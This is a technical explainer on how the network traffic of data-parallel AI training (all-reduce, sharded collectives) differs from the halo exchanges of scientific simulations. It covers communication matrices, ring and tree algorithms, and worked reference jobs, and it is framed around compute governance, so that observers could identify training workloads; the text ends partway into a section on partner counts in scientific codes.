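# All-reduce and halo exchange as network signatures of AI training and scientific simulation

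## Why parallel jobs communicate, and what a communication matrix shows

A parallel job is a single computation that runs on many processors at once. Weather forecasts, simulations of colliding stars and the training of large neural networks all run this way, because one processor would need years to finish the work or could not hold the data. Each processor works on a piece of the problem, but the pieces depend on one another, so the processors have to exchange data over the network for as long as the job runs.

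How the programmer splits the problem determines what data the machines exchange and which machines exchange it. Training adds up contributions from every machine at every step, in very large volumes. A simulation of a physical system mostly swaps thin slices of data between machines that hold adjacent regions of space. The two can still be hard to tell apart by watching the network, because some training traffic runs between neighbors and some simulations send data from every machine to every other.

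Computing centers grant time on a machine for a stated purpose. In *Fingerprinting Communication and Computation on HPC Machines*, Peisert (2010) asked how a center could check whether users were running what they had applied to run, were misusing their allocation, or were outsiders with stolen credentials. The program's file name is weak evidence because anyone can rename a file. People who design checks on rules and agreements about AI development also want to know what a job is doing. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue that cloud companies could use data they largely hold already to tell whether a large workload is training a model or running one.

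### One problem, many ranks

A parallel job runs as a set of numbered processes called ranks. On GPU machines there is usually one rank per GPU, the chip that does most of the arithmetic.

A simulation of heat spreading through a square metal plate might store the temperature at 1,200 by 1,200 points and divide them among four ranks, in horizontal strips of 300 rows each. At every step, the new temperature of a point depends on its old temperature and those of the four points around it. Most points have all four neighbors in the same strip, but where two strips meet, one neighbor belongs to another rank. Neighboring ranks therefore exchange the rows along their shared edge before each step, which is called a halo exchange. Programmers call the fixed pattern of surrounding points a stencil. *Efficient Process-to-Node Mapping Algorithms for Stencil Computations* (2020) describes the general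 case, in which each process repeatedly exchanges data with a small set of neighbors and every process follows the same pattern.

Data parallelism, the simplest way to parallelize training, splits the training examples among the ranks. Each rank has a full copy of the model and uses its own examples to compute a gradient, a list with one number per model weight that gives the direction in which that weight should change. The copies would drift apart if each rank applied only its own gradient, so every rank needs the sum of all the gradients before it can update its weights. Rank 3 needs rank 0's gradient as much as rank 2's, so neighboring ranks have no special role.

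### Messages and collectives

A halo exchange consists of point-to-point messages, each from one rank to one other rank. Training jobs sum gradients with a collective, an operation in which every rank of a group takes part. NVIDIA's *Collective Operations*, part of the manual for its communication library, defines each rank's input and output in these operations. The table applies four of these definitions to four ranks with four numbers each.

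| Rank | Buffer before | After all-reduce | After reduce-scatter | After all-gather of the reduce-scatter results | After all-to-all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 1111 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 1, 10, 100, 1000 |
| 1 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 2222 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 2, 20, 200, 2000 |
| 2 | 100, 200, 300, 400 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 3333 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 3, 30, 300, 3000 |
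| 3 | 1000, 2000, 3000, 4000 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 4444 | 1111, 2222, 3333, 4444 | 4, 40, 400, 4000 |

An all-reduce adds the ranks' buffers position by position, or takes their maximum or minimum, and gives every rank the whole result. A reduce-scatter does the same addition but leaves each rank with only one piece of the result. An all-gather does no arithmetic. It collects a piece from each rank and gives every rank all the pieces in rank order. A reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather produces the same result as an all-reduce, so training software can use the pair instead. An all-to-all also does no arithmetic, but each rank sends a different piece to every other rank. If each rank's pieces start as one row of a table, the all-to-all exchanges the table's rows and columns.

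Every rank in the group has to make the same collective call with the same amount of data. NVIDIA warns that a mismatch can cause hangs, crashes and corrupted data. Because of this requirement, a collective leaves matching records on all the ranks in its group, which is useful to an observer.

### The libraries and the machine

Programmers rarely write the code that moves the data, because most scientific codes use MPI, the Message Passing Interface, a written standard with several competing implementations. *The State of MPI* (Schulz, 2026) dates the standard's design to 1992 and its first ratified version, which had 228 pages, to 1994. The current version, 5.0, dates from June 2025 and has 1,189 pages. MPI's original core was sends and receives between two processes and collectives among groups of processes.

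NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library, is much narrower than general-purpose frameworks such as MPI because it handles only traffic between GPUs (Hu, Shen and colleagues, *Demystifying NCCL*, 2025). Like MPI, it organizes ranks into groups called communicators and numbers the n members of each from 0 to n−1. A GPU can be rank 5 in one communicator and rank 1 in another, so anyone who combines records from different communicators has to translate the numbers first.

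NCCL is the de facto standard for distributed training on GPUs, according to *HCCL* (2026), which describes Meta's equivalent for its own AI chips. *Tools-CC-Bench* (2026) gives MPI the same status in scientific computing. The choice of library is therefore a clue to what a job is, but a weak one, because scientific codes can call NCCL too, and NCCL offers point-to-point sends and receives as well as collectives. A programmer can bundle those sends and receives into an all-to-all, so the same exchange may appear in one job's log as a collective and in another's as a batch of point-to-point messages.

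Beneath the libraries, a GPU cluster has two layers of network. Inside a server, GPUs exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct GPU-to-GPU connection, or over the slower PCIe bus. In some recent machines, NVLink spans a whole rack. Between servers, data goes through network cards and switches, using InfiniBand or RoCE, a form of Ethernet that lets one machine write directly into another's memory. The switches often form a fat tree, with the servers at the bottom and, in the textbook version, as much total capacity at each level of switches as at the level below. Any server can then reach any other at full speed, and the traffic pattern depends more on the job than on the wiring.

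An observer at the switches sees only part of that pattern. In *Mapping Matters*, Müller Korndörfer, Bielert and colleagues (2020) ran scientific codes on 64 ranks, four on each of 16 servers. If a job on that machine cuts its grid into 64 strips and fills the servers in order, 48 of the 63 pairs of adjacent strips share a server, and their exchanges never reach a switch. Some training traffic also stays off the switches. *MonkeyTree* (2026) breaks down one training step of two large language models on 128 GPUs. The largest share of the traffic came from splitting the arithmetic inside each layer, and all of it stayed on the links within servers.

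### Building and reading a communication matrix

A communication matrix is a table with one row and one column per process (rank). *Pipit* (Bhatele, Dhakal and colleagues, 2023), a software library for analyzing records of parallel programs, lets the user fill it with either the number of messages or the volume of data sent between each pair of processes.

The heated plate is small enough to do by hand. An edge row has 1,200 numbers of 8 bytes each, or 9,600 bytes. Let the job run for 100 steps, and let ranks 1, 2 and 3 also send rank 0 a single 8-byte number at each step, the largest temperature change in their strip, for a progress log. With senders as rows and receivers as columns, the totals are these (messages first, then bytes):

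| From \ to | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100 / 960,000 | – | – |
| 1 | 200 / 960,800 | – | 100 / 960,000 | – |
| 2 | 100 / 800 | 100 / 960,000 | – | 100 / 960,000 |
| 3 | 100 / 800 | – | 100 / 960,000 | – |

This job produces three different matrices, depending on what is recorded. If the matrix records only whether two ranks communicated, 8 of the 12 possible cells are full, and rank 0 looks like a hub that receives messages from every other rank. Message counts also make rank 0 look like a hub, since the cell from rank 1 to rank 0 has the highest count, and the cells for log messages from ranks 2 and 3 have counts as high as those for halo exchange alone. Measured in bytes, the matrix shows a chain of neighbors instead, because a log cell holds 800 bytes and a halo cell holds 960,000. In a color plot, a linear scale makes the small entries invisible, so Bhatele and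 colleagues use a logarithmic scale to bring out fainter patterns.

Real codes behave the same way. *Communication Requirements and Interconnect Optimization for High-End Scientific Applications*, by Kamil, Oliker and colleagues, reports the MPI calls of eight scientific codes on 256 processors. In SuperLU, which solves large systems of equations, every rank communicated with every other. Excluding messages under 2 kilobytes, which are too short to make full use of a link, reduced the number of partners to 30. The library's developers also give a histogram of message sizes for Laghos, a scientific code they ran on 32 processes. Messages under 1,350 bytes made up 44 percent of the messages but can have carried less than a tenth of the data. A communication matrix is therefore hard to interpret without a label for what its entries measure, such as message counts or bytes.

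Three shapes come up again and again. For eight ranks they look like this, with a mark wherever the row's rank sends to the column's:

```
   diagonals            blocks               full

. # . . . . . .    . # # # . . . .    . # # # # # # #
# . # . . . . .    # . # # . . . .    # . # # # # # #
. # . # . . . .    # # . # . . . .    # # . # # # # #
. . # . # . . .    # # # . . . . .    # # # . # # # #
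. . . # . # . .    . . . . . # # #    # # # # . # # #
. . . . # . # .    . . . . # . # #    # # # # # . # #
. . . . . # . #    . . . . # # . #    # # # # # # . #
. . . . . . # .    . . . . # # # .    # # # # # # # .
```

Lines parallel to the main diagonal mean that each rank communicates with ranks at a fixed distance in the numbering. A grid cut into strips gives one line on either side of the diagonal. If the program cuts the grid into a 4 by 4 array of tiles and numbers them row by row, each tile has neighbors at distance 1 and at distance 4, which adds two lines further out. The spacing of the lines therefore shows how the grid was divided. Cactus, an astrophysics code that Kamil and colleagues measured, works on a three-dimensional grid, and its matrix had several such lines, with at most 6 partners per rank out of a possible 255.

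Blocks mean that ranks communicate within groups. AMD's *NCCL/RCCL collective operations guide*, which covers the company's counterpart to NCCL, explains that training produces blocks because not every rank exchanges data with every other in every step, and the software defines subsets of ranks for particular collectives. The pattern also depends on how the ranks are numbered. If the two groups of four in the drawing were the even and odd ranks, the same traffic would appear as a checkerboard.

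A full matrix means that every rank exchanges data with every other rank. PARATEC, a materials science code in the same set of eight, had a full matrix because it repeatedly rearranges its entire data set across all ranks, yet 99.8 percent of its MPI calls were point-to-point. A full matrix therefore doesn't prove that a job used collectives, nor does a log without collectives prove that the job's traffic was between neighbors.

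How to read a communication matrix depends on how it was drawn. Müller Korndörfer and colleagues put senders on the vertical axis and receivers on the horizontal axis, with rank 0 in the upper left corner. Kamil and colleagues merged the two directions, so their matrices are always symmetric, and the symmetry doesn't show that the codes send equal traffic both ways.

Collectives are harder to show in a communication matrix than point-to-point messages. A point-to-point message has a sender and a receiver, but an all-reduce is a single call by the whole group, and Peisert notes that the "to" field in the MPI log means nothing for it. To put an all-reduce in a matrix, someone has to work out which bytes went where, which depends on the method the library chose. *Monitoring Collective Communication Among GPUs* (Soytürk, Akhtar and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that does this for NCCL by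 intercepting its calls. If the library passes the data around a ring, each rank sends only to the next one, and the matrix shows a single line beside the diagonal. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) describes that line as the well-known pattern of purely data-parallel training. An all-reduce involves every rank, but its matrix can resemble that of a simulation whose ranks exchange data only with their neighbors.

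Message size is the more promising way to distinguish training from simulation. Soytürk and colleagues profiled a translation model in data-parallel training on eight GPUs. Its 30,739 all-reduce calls accounted for more than 99 percent of the bytes the tool recorded and averaged about 119 megabytes each. In the eight scientific codes, about 90 percent of the collective messages were 2 kilobytes or smaller, and almost half of the collective calls used buffers of less than 100 bytes. The measurements were made more than a decade apart on very different machines, and one translation model does not represent all AI training. But the sizes differ by a factor of tens of thousands, so the comparison can tolerate large errors.

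## How data-parallel training produces all-reduce traffic

In data-parallel training, the size of the model determines how much data the GPUs have to sum at each step. In *The Life of a Token*, Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate the gradient's size as the number of weights, or parameters, times the bytes per gradient value. A GPU therefore has the same amount of data to send whether it has processed ten examples or a thousand.

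### One training step

A step begins with the forward pass, in which each GPU runs its own examples through the model's layers and measures the error. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and computes the gradient for each layer's weights, so the last layer's gradient is ready first. The GPUs sum their gradients and divide by the number of GPUs, and each GPU makes the same change to its own copy of the weights.

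The summing can start before the backward pass ends. PyTorch, a widely used framework for training neural networks, groups gradients into buckets and starts an all-reduce on each bucket as soon as all its gradients are ready, while the GPU keeps computing. PyTorch fills the buckets in roughly the reverse order of the layers, because the gradients should become ready in that order.

Message size depends on the software as well as the model. The default bucket size is 25 MB, and when Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) recorded the messages of three models in *Understanding Communication Characteristics of Distributed Training*, they found many close to that size. The largest, at 392 MB, came from VGG16, an image classifier with a few very large layers. The same study trained a 3-billion-parameter language model with DeepSpeed, Microsoft's training library, which by default did not overlap this summing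 with the backward pass. The recorded GPU, which held about an eighth of the model, sent its gradients as a single 741 MB message per step.

Overlapping communication with computation hides the delay, but the bytes still cross the links, where a counter can register them. Engineers often describe such communication as hidden or free. *Autoregressive Physics-Informed Neural Operator Surrogates and Joint 4-D Seismic-Production Bayesian History Matching* (2026), which trains a neural network to stand in for an oil reservoir simulation, reports overlapped all-reduces of about 800 MB that added almost no time.

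Some backward passes produce no traffic. If a GPU's memory can't hold all of its examples for a step, it processes them in several batches, adds up the gradients locally and communicates after the last batch. Avesani and colleagues work through an example with 128 million parameters on eight GPUs, in which each GPU processes two batches and then joins the others in summing 256 MB of gradients.

### Four GPUs in a ring

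In the simplest all-reduce, every GPU sends its whole gradient to all the others. With d GPUs and a gradient of M bytes, each GPU sends (d − 1)M bytes. On 64 GPUs, that is 63 full gradients per GPU, compared with fewer than two in a ring all-reduce.

This example uses the four ranks from the earlier table of collectives, each with a buffer of four numbers in positions labelled A, B, C and D. Each rank sends only to the next one, and rank 3 sends to rank 0. The table below shows what each rank sends in each round.

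| Round | Rank 0 to 1 | Rank 1 to 2 | Rank 2 to 3 | Rank 3 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D: 4 | A: 10 | B: 200 | C: 3000 |
| 2 | C: 3003 | D: 44 | A: 110 | B: 2200 |
| 3 | B: 2202 | C: 3033 | D: 444 | A: 1110 |
| 4 | A: 1111 | B: 2222 | C: 3333 | D: 4444 |
| 5 | D: 4444 | A: 1111 | B: 2222 | C: 3333 |
| 6 | C: 3333 | D: 4444 | A: 1111 | B: 2222 |

Piece A starts at rank 1, which sends its value of 10 to rank 2. Rank 2 adds its own 100 and sends 110 to rank 3, rank 3 adds 1,000 and sends 1,110 to rank 0, and rank 0 adds 1 to complete the sum, 1,111. The other pieces travel the same way from different starting points, so every link is busy in every round. After three rounds, called a reduce-scatter, each rank holds one finished piece. In the remaining three rounds, called an all-gather, the ranks pass the finished pieces round the ring unchanged.

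Each rank has sent six pieces, each a quarter of the buffer, or 1.5M bytes in all. With d ranks there are d − 1 rounds in each half and each piece has M/d bytes, so

bytes sent per GPU = 2(d − 1)/d × M.

Each GPU also receives that much. The factor is 1.75 for 8 GPUs, 1.97 for 64 and 1.998 for 1,024. An observer who measures the bytes per GPU can therefore halve that number to estimate the gradient's size, but learns almost nothing about how many GPUs took part.

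### Trees, channels and NCCL's choice

A ring all-reduce on 64 GPUs takes 126 rounds, one after another, and each has a fixed startup delay. For a small buffer, these delays add up to more than the time spent moving data.

NCCL's main alternative to the ring is a tree. GPUs at the bottom send their data to a parent, which adds its own and passes the sum upward. The GPU at the top completes the sum and sends it back down. Avesani and colleagues say a balanced tree takes about 2 log₂ d rounds, or 12 for 64 GPUs. The tree moves the same total volume as the ring, because each of its d − 1 connections carries M bytes up and M bytes down.

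In a single tree the load would be uneven, because a GPU at the bottom sends M bytes while one in the middle with two children sends M up and 2M down. According to Hu and colleagues, NCCL links the GPUs inside each server in a chain, branches only between servers, and uses two trees arranged so that no server is in the middle of both. Each tree carries half the data, so a server that sends 3M/2 bytes in one sends M/2 in the other, for a total of about 2M again. A byte counter would therefore show about the same total for ring and tree, but a communication matrix could distinguish them because a server in the trees has several partners.

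NCCL also splits each collective among channels, which work on separate parts of the buffer in parallel and can send data out of a server through different network cards. In *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers*, Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues (2026) ran a ring all-reduce of 128 MiB (about 134 MB) on 64 GPUs, for which NCCL chose eight channels. Each channel handles 16 MiB, which the ring divides into 64 pieces of 256 KiB, so the data in a single 128 MiB library call crosses the network in much smaller transfers. The contrast in message size between training and simulation therefore holds for records of library calls but doesn't carry over directly to individual transfers on the wire.

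Users rarely choose the algorithm. NVIDIA's *Understanding NCCL Tuning to Accelerate GPU to GPU Communication* describes a cost model that selects it based on the GPU type, the network and the properties of each method, and a separate scheduler that sets the chunk size. Hu and colleagues found that, on 16 servers, the ring was faster for large messages and the tree was faster for small ones. For small messages, NCCL may also use a low-latency format that attaches a 4-byte flag to every 4 bytes of data, which doubles the data sent. The formula is therefore most reliable for the large messages that make up nearly all gradient traffic, except where the switches do the additions.

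The choice can change between versions of the library because NVIDIA retunes the defaults in newer releases, according to its *Performance and tuning*. In version 2.19, which Hu and colleagues studied, all-gather and reduce-scatter had no tree algorithm. NVIDIA added one for small to medium messages in version 2.23. A software update could therefore change a job's communication matrix even if the training code stays the same.

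### Sharded training

Plain data parallelism wastes memory because every GPU stores a full copy of the weights, gradients and optimizer state (the extra numbers that the update rule keeps for each weight). *ZeRO* (2019) introduced a way to shard these, so that each of the d GPUs keeps only its own share. Stage 1 shards the optimizer state, stage 2 adds the gradients, and stage 3 adds the weights.

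At stage 2, a GPU that updates only one sixty-fourth of the weights needs only that part of the summed gradient, which it receives through a reduce-scatter. After the update, an all-gather distributes the new weights to all GPUs. Each GPU sends (d − 1)/d × M bytes in each operation, so the total equals that of an all-reduce. But the log may contain no all-reduce of gradients, so a search for that call alone could miss the job.

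Stage 3 costs more because no GPU has a complete set of weights to compute with. Before each layer's forward computation, the GPUs all-gather its weights, and afterwards they discard what isn't their own. In the backward pass they gather the same weights again, compute the gradient and reduce-scatter it. With weights and gradients of M bytes each, this gives

bytes sent per GPU = 3(d − 1)/d × M,

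or 1.5 times the plain volume. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025) considers stage 3 inefficient on slow networks and with small batches for this reason.

PyTorch implements full sharding as fully sharded data parallel (FSDP). In the current version, FSDP2, the programmer marks parts of the model as groups, and there is no bucket size. PyTorch runs one all-gather before each group's forward computation and one reduce-scatter after its backward computation. If the programmer marks only the model as a whole, each operation covers the entire model. AxoNN divides the model more finely, handling each linear layer separately. *The Big Send-off* (2025) compares three frameworks and finds a wide range of buffer sizes in AxoNN.

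The second all-gather is optional. PyTorch can keep the gathered weights in memory after the forward pass, which brings the volume back to 2(d − 1)/d × M but uses more memory. *TorchTitan* (2024), a PyTorch system for training language models, by default keeps only the final block of layers gathered, since the backward pass uses that block immediately.

### A reference training job

The table applies these formulas to an example to give a sense of scale. Its first five rows are assumptions, and the rest follow from them. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model processes.

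| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | assumption |
| Bytes per weight or gradient number | 2 | assumption |
| GPUs | 64, eight per server | assumption |
| Tokens per step, all GPUs together | 4 million | assumption |
| Sustained speed per GPU | 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second | assumption |
| Gradient size | 14 GB | 7 billion × 2 |
| Sent per GPU per step, all-reduce | 27.6 GB | 14 × 2 × 63/64 |
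| Sent per GPU per step, fully sharded | 41.3 GB | 14 × 3 × 63/64 |
| Operations per step | 1.68 × 10¹⁷ | 6 × 7 billion × 4 million |
| Step time | 6.6 seconds | operations ÷ (64 × 4 × 10¹⁴) |
| Average rate per GPU, all-reduce | 4.2 GB/s | 27.6 ÷ 6.6 |
| Average rate per GPU, fully sharded | 6.3 GB/s | 41.3 ÷ 6.6 |

The assumptions are not extreme. Avesani and colleagues give about 3.2 million tokens per step for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The sustained speed is about 40 percent of the 989 trillion operations per second that *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* lists as the peak of its NVIDIA Hopper GPUs. The factor of 6 counts two operations per parameter and token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. Many jobs recompute intermediate results to save memory, which raises the factor to 8 and the step time to 8.75 seconds, and lowers the all-reduce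 rate to just over 3 GB/s. The step time also assumes that communication never delays computation.

The average rate doesn't depend on the number of parameters. A model ten times larger would send ten times as many bytes per step, but each step would also take ten times as long, so the rate would stay at 4.2 GB/s. The rate depends on how many tokens each GPU processes between updates and how fast it processes them. Halving the tokens per step doubles the rate. To estimate a model's size, an observer therefore needs the bytes per step, which requires finding where each step begins and ends. Even then the answer isn't unique, because 3.5 billion parameters at 4 bytes each give the same 14 GB as 7 billion at 2 bytes each.

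Most of these bytes stay inside a server. A ring enters a server at one GPU, passes through the other seven over NVLink and leaves from the last, so only one hop in eight crosses the network. NCCL's channels spread the network traffic over several cards without changing the total. Each server in the reference job therefore sends 27.6 GB to the next server per step, one eighth of what its GPUs send in total. If the server has eight network cards and shares the load evenly, each card averages about 0.5 GB/s.

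The average also doesn't show how short the bursts can be. The Hopper servers in *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* each have eight 400-gigabit cards, or 400 GB/s in total. At that speed, 27.6 GB would take 0.07 seconds, about 1 percent of the step. Through a single 100-gigabit card it would take 2.2 seconds, a third of the step. At either speed, PyTorch's 25 MB buckets would split the traffic into some 560 separate all-reduces, spread over a backward pass of about 4.4 seconds if each GPU processed all its tokens in one batch.

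The sharded figure of 41.3 GB is much less certain than the plain one, because several common settings change it:

- Many systems send the weights in 2 bytes but sum the gradients in 4 to limit rounding errors. *The Endgame of FSDP Communication* (2026) describes this conversion in FSDP2. It doubles the reduce-scatter and raises the total to 55 GB.
- If each GPU splits its tokens into four batches and shards the weights again after each pass, the gathers and reduce-scatters recur for every batch. The total is then about 165 GB, whereas a plain all-reduce after the last batch still costs 27.6 GB.
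- *ZeRO++* (2023) compresses the data and keeps a second copy of the weights within each server. Its developers calculate a reduction in traffic between servers from 3M to 0.75M, or 10.5 GB here.
- Hybrid sharding spreads the weights over a group of GPUs and keeps a full set in each group. In *SS-HSDP* (2026), the groups combine their gradients with an extra all-reduce after the reduce-scatter, so all three collectives appear in one job.

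The same model on the same 64 GPUs could therefore send from about 10 to 165 GB, although the lowest figure counts only traffic between servers. The formulas work well when the configuration is known, but someone who sees only the traffic has to work out the configuration too.

### How regular the traffic is in practice

The training configuration is enough to calculate the traffic volumes without a trial run. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* compares calculated and measured traffic for language models of 39 to 145 billion parameters, and the two agree closely. These jobs combined data parallelism with tensor and pipeline parallelism, and most of the study's experiments had only two copies of the model. The evidence for data parallelism alone comes mostly from smaller jobs, such as the image and language models that Li and colleagues trained on 4 to 32 GPUs.

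Timing is harder to predict than volume. The later study's estimates of computation and communication time were about 95 percent accurate for most of its language models, but they relied on benchmarks of the GPUs' computing efficiency and the share of the network's nominal speed they achieved. The network software alone can make a large difference. When Li and colleagues trained VGG16 over RoCE instead of ordinary TCP, the gradients were the same size, but communication took half as long and the whole step ran 1.5 times faster.

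Both studies describe a steady on-off pattern within one job on one machine. Traffic flows while the GPUs communicate and drops to little or none while they only compute, and this cycle repeats at every step. The calls in library records are just as repetitive. Bonato and colleagues traced one step of data-parallel training of Llama 8B, an open language model from Meta, on 16 GPUs. Each GPU made 202 collective calls, but the researchers found only 15 distinct kinds when they sorted the calls by operation, algorithm, size, ranks and a few other properties. Twelve were ring operations, and the other three were tree reductions of negligible size.

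The quiet periods can be short. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* also reports on five unnamed production models, trained on 384 to 1,664 GPUs at a partner company, in which communication took up to 20, 27, 53, 43 and 55 percent of the step time. The paper doesn't break these shares down by type of traffic, so it is unclear how much of the time went to summing gradients. In the paper's own language-model runs, data-parallel communication took about 1 percent of the step, and most of the other communication came from tensor parallelism, which splits the arithmetic inside each layer.

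## How simulations exchange boundary data, and how much they also use collectives

In domain decomposition, a simulation divides space among its ranks. The amount of data it sends depends on the area of the surfaces where the pieces meet, whereas the traffic of a data-parallel training job depends on the size of the model. Most of the simulation's traffic passes between neighbors, but many simulations also need a few numbers from all ranks at once, which they get with the same all-reduce that training uses.

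### Ghost cells

To update the cells at the edge of its block, a rank needs values from its neighbors. It keeps an extra layer of cells around its block, called ghost cells, and fills them with copies of its neighbors' edge cells before each step. It can then update all of its own cells without further communication. *Ghost Cell Pattern* (Kjolstad and Snir, 2010) points out that requesting each value only when it is needed would produce many small messages in the middle of the computation, each with its own delay.

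In two dimensions, a block of 4 by 4 cells with one ghost layer looks like this:

```
c g g g g c
g o o o o g
g o o o o g      o = cell the rank owns
g o o o o g      g = copy from a side neighbor
g o o o o g      c = copy from a diagonal neighbor
c g g g g c
```

A stencil needs the corners of the halo only if it uses diagonal cells as well as those to the left, right, top and bottom. Each corner belongs to a different rank. A three-dimensional block has 26 neighbors, with 6 across its faces, 12 across its edges and 8 across its corners.

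Those 26 neighbors receive very different amounts of data. If a block is 512 cells wide and each cell holds 40 bytes, the block sends 10.5 MB to each neighbor that shares a face, 20 KB to each that shares an edge and 40 bytes to each that shares a corner. Nearly all the bytes therefore go to the six face neighbors, even if the program sends 26 messages.

Many programs avoid the 20 small messages by exchanging data in waves, as Kjolstad and Snir describe. In the drawing, each rank first swaps columns of four cells with its left and right neighbors, then rows of six cells with the ranks above and below. The two extra cells in each row hold corner values received in the first wave, so data from diagonal neighbors arrives through an intermediate rank. In three dimensions, the exchange takes three waves and six partners. The fluid simulation LBCFD, one of eight codes that Kamil and colleagues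 measured, moves data in 27 directions on its grid, yet each rank exchanged messages with only six others.

A rank can also keep more layers than the stencil needs. With three layers, it can take three steps between exchanges, because each step uses up one layer. The total data stays about the same, but the messages are three times larger and come a third as often, and neighboring ranks duplicate some arithmetic. An observer who counted each burst of messages as one time step would undercount the steps.

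### Surface, volume and a reference job

A cube of n by n by n cells has n³ cells to update and 6n² cells to send, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight and the traffic by four. Programmers prefer nearly cubic blocks because they send less data for the same number of cells. A grid of 2,048 cells on each side can be split into 64 cubes of 512 cells a side or 64 slabs 32 cells thick. At 40 bytes per cell, a cube sends 63 MB per step to its six neighbors, while a slab sends 336 MB to its two.

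The cubes serve here as a reference simulation job, to set beside the reference training job. Its first seven rows are assumptions.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 64, as 4 × 4 × 4 blocks, eight per server | assumption |
| Cells per block | 512 × 512 × 512, or 134 million | assumption |
| Data per cell | five variables of 8 bytes | assumption |
| Ghost layers | 1 | assumption |
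| Outer boundaries | opposite sides connect, so every block has six neighbors | assumption |
| Exchanges per step | 1 | assumption |
| Step time | 5 milliseconds | assumption |
| Data per face | 10.5 MB | 512 × 512 × 5 × 8 |
| Sent per GPU per step | 63 MB | 6 × 10.5 |
| Average rate per GPU | 12.6 GB/s | 63 MB ÷ 5 ms |
| Average rate per GPU between servers | 6.3 GB/s | three of the six faces |

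The simulation's average of 12.6 GB/s is three times the reference training job's 4.2 GB/s, so heavier traffic does not identify the training job. Between servers, the simulation averages 6.3 GB/s per GPU and the training job about 0.5 GB/s. The gap is wider there because the training job's ring all-reduce sends most of its data over the links inside each server.

The result depends heavily on the step time, and 5 milliseconds is close to the fastest possible. In each step the GPU has to read and write all 5.4 GB of its variables at least once, which takes 3.6 milliseconds at an assumed memory speed of 3 TB/s. Only a simple code could come near that. A solver that does ten times as much work per cell would need 50 milliseconds and average 1.3 GB/s, less than the training job. A simulation's average rate can therefore be higher or lower than a training job's.

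Block size matters too. If each cell has b bytes and takes t seconds to compute, then

bytes per second per GPU = 6n²b ÷ n³t = 6b/(nt).

Halving the width of the blocks doubles the rate, so the same simulation produces heavier traffic per GPU when its user spreads it over more GPUs. In training, by contrast, the number of parameters cancels out of the average rate.

The two workloads differ much more reliably in how many bytes they send per step. In 6.6 seconds, the training job completes one step, sending 27.6 GB from each GPU and then updating its weights. The simulation completes more than a thousand steps in that time and sends 63 MB in each.

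Measurements of MFC, a program that simulates fluid flow, fit this account. In *Testing and benchmarking emerging supercomputers via the MFC flow solver* (2025), every rank on the Frontier supercomputer has a block of 200 by 200 by 200 cells, so all halo exchanges are the same size. If the grid grows in proportion to the number of GPUs, the traffic per GPU should stay constant. When the developers scaled MFC this way, it kept 97 percent of its efficiency from 64 to 9,200 GPUs on the Alps machine and 99 percent from 64 to 32,768 on El Capitan.

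Simulations scale less efficiently when a fixed grid is divided among more GPUs. *MFC 5.0* (2025) reports that on the older Summit machine, using 16 times as many GPUs reduced efficiency to 51 percent for runs that started with 8 million cells per GPU, and to 77 percent for runs that started with 32 million. Smaller blocks have more surface relative to their volume, so they exchange more boundary data per cell. They may also have too few cells to keep a GPU busy, so communication may not account for the whole loss.

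### Particles

Programs that simulate atoms divide space in the same way, but the atoms move. The widely used program LAMMPS gives each rank a region and the atoms in it. Atoms exert short-range forces up to a cutoff distance, so each rank also keeps ghost atoms, which are copies of the atoms just outside its region. LAMMPS's *Communication* describes how ranks update these copies in three stages, one per dimension, and pass corner atoms along as in the grid exchange. At every step, each rank sends its atoms' positions to the ranks that hold copies, and those ranks can also send back the forces they compute on the copies.

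Finding the atoms close enough to interact takes time, so the program stores a list of pairs and uses it for several steps. The list includes pairs slightly beyond the cutoff, within a margin called the skin. The usual rule, given in LAMMPS's *Neighbor lists*, is that the ranks rebuild their lists when any atom has moved half the skin distance. At that point they also transfer atoms that have crossed into another region. An atom on any rank can trigger the rebuild on all of them, so the ranks need a reduction of a single number to determine when to rebuild.

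In a traffic record, position updates should therefore appear as runs of constant-size messages between the same partners. Each rebuild interrupts the run and slightly changes the message sizes, because the boundary regions then hold different numbers of atoms. In a training job, the sizes of gradient messages don't drift this way as long as the configuration stays the same.

The partners can also change. If atoms crowd into one part of the box, equal regions give some ranks much more work than others. LAMMPS's *Partitioning* describes three remedies: arranging the regions in a different grid, shifting the boundaries between them, or cutting the box into unequal tiles, which can have several neighbors on one side. In *Communication characteristics of large-scale scientific applications for contemporary cluster architectures*, Vetter and Mueller (2003) noticed newer codes moving from fixed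 communication patterns to ones that evolve during the run, including codes that refine their grid where the solution needs more detail.

On GPUs these exchanges can be very frequent. Doijade, Alekseenko and colleagues (2025) report in *Redesigning GROMACS Halo Exchange* that GROMACS, another molecular dynamics program, runs 5,000 to 10,000 steps a second at its fastest on several GPUs, or one step every 100 to 200 microseconds. The messages are fairly small. If a GPU has 100,000 atoms at the density of water, they fill a cube about 10 nanometers wide. With a cutoff of 1.2 nanometers, about 12,000 of those atoms lie within the cutoff of one face, and their positions take about 144 KB at three 4-byte numbers each.

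At that pace, the delay of coordinating each message through the CPU seriously slows the simulation. Doijade and colleagues replaced MPI with NVSHMEM, an NVIDIA library that lets a GPU write directly into another GPU's memory, and achieved speedups of up to a factor of two on several servers linked by NVLink. An MPI log of such a run would not include the halo exchange. *Co-Design and Evaluation of a CPU-Free MPI GPU Communication Abstraction and Implementation* (2026) addresses the same delay within MPI by letting the GPU trigger transfers the program has queued in advance.

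### How many partners real codes have

Neighbor exchange describes the communication of some scientific codes well and others poorly. The table gives results from Kamil and colleagues for 256 processors, so each rank could have at most 255 partners. The partner counts exclude messages under 2 KB.

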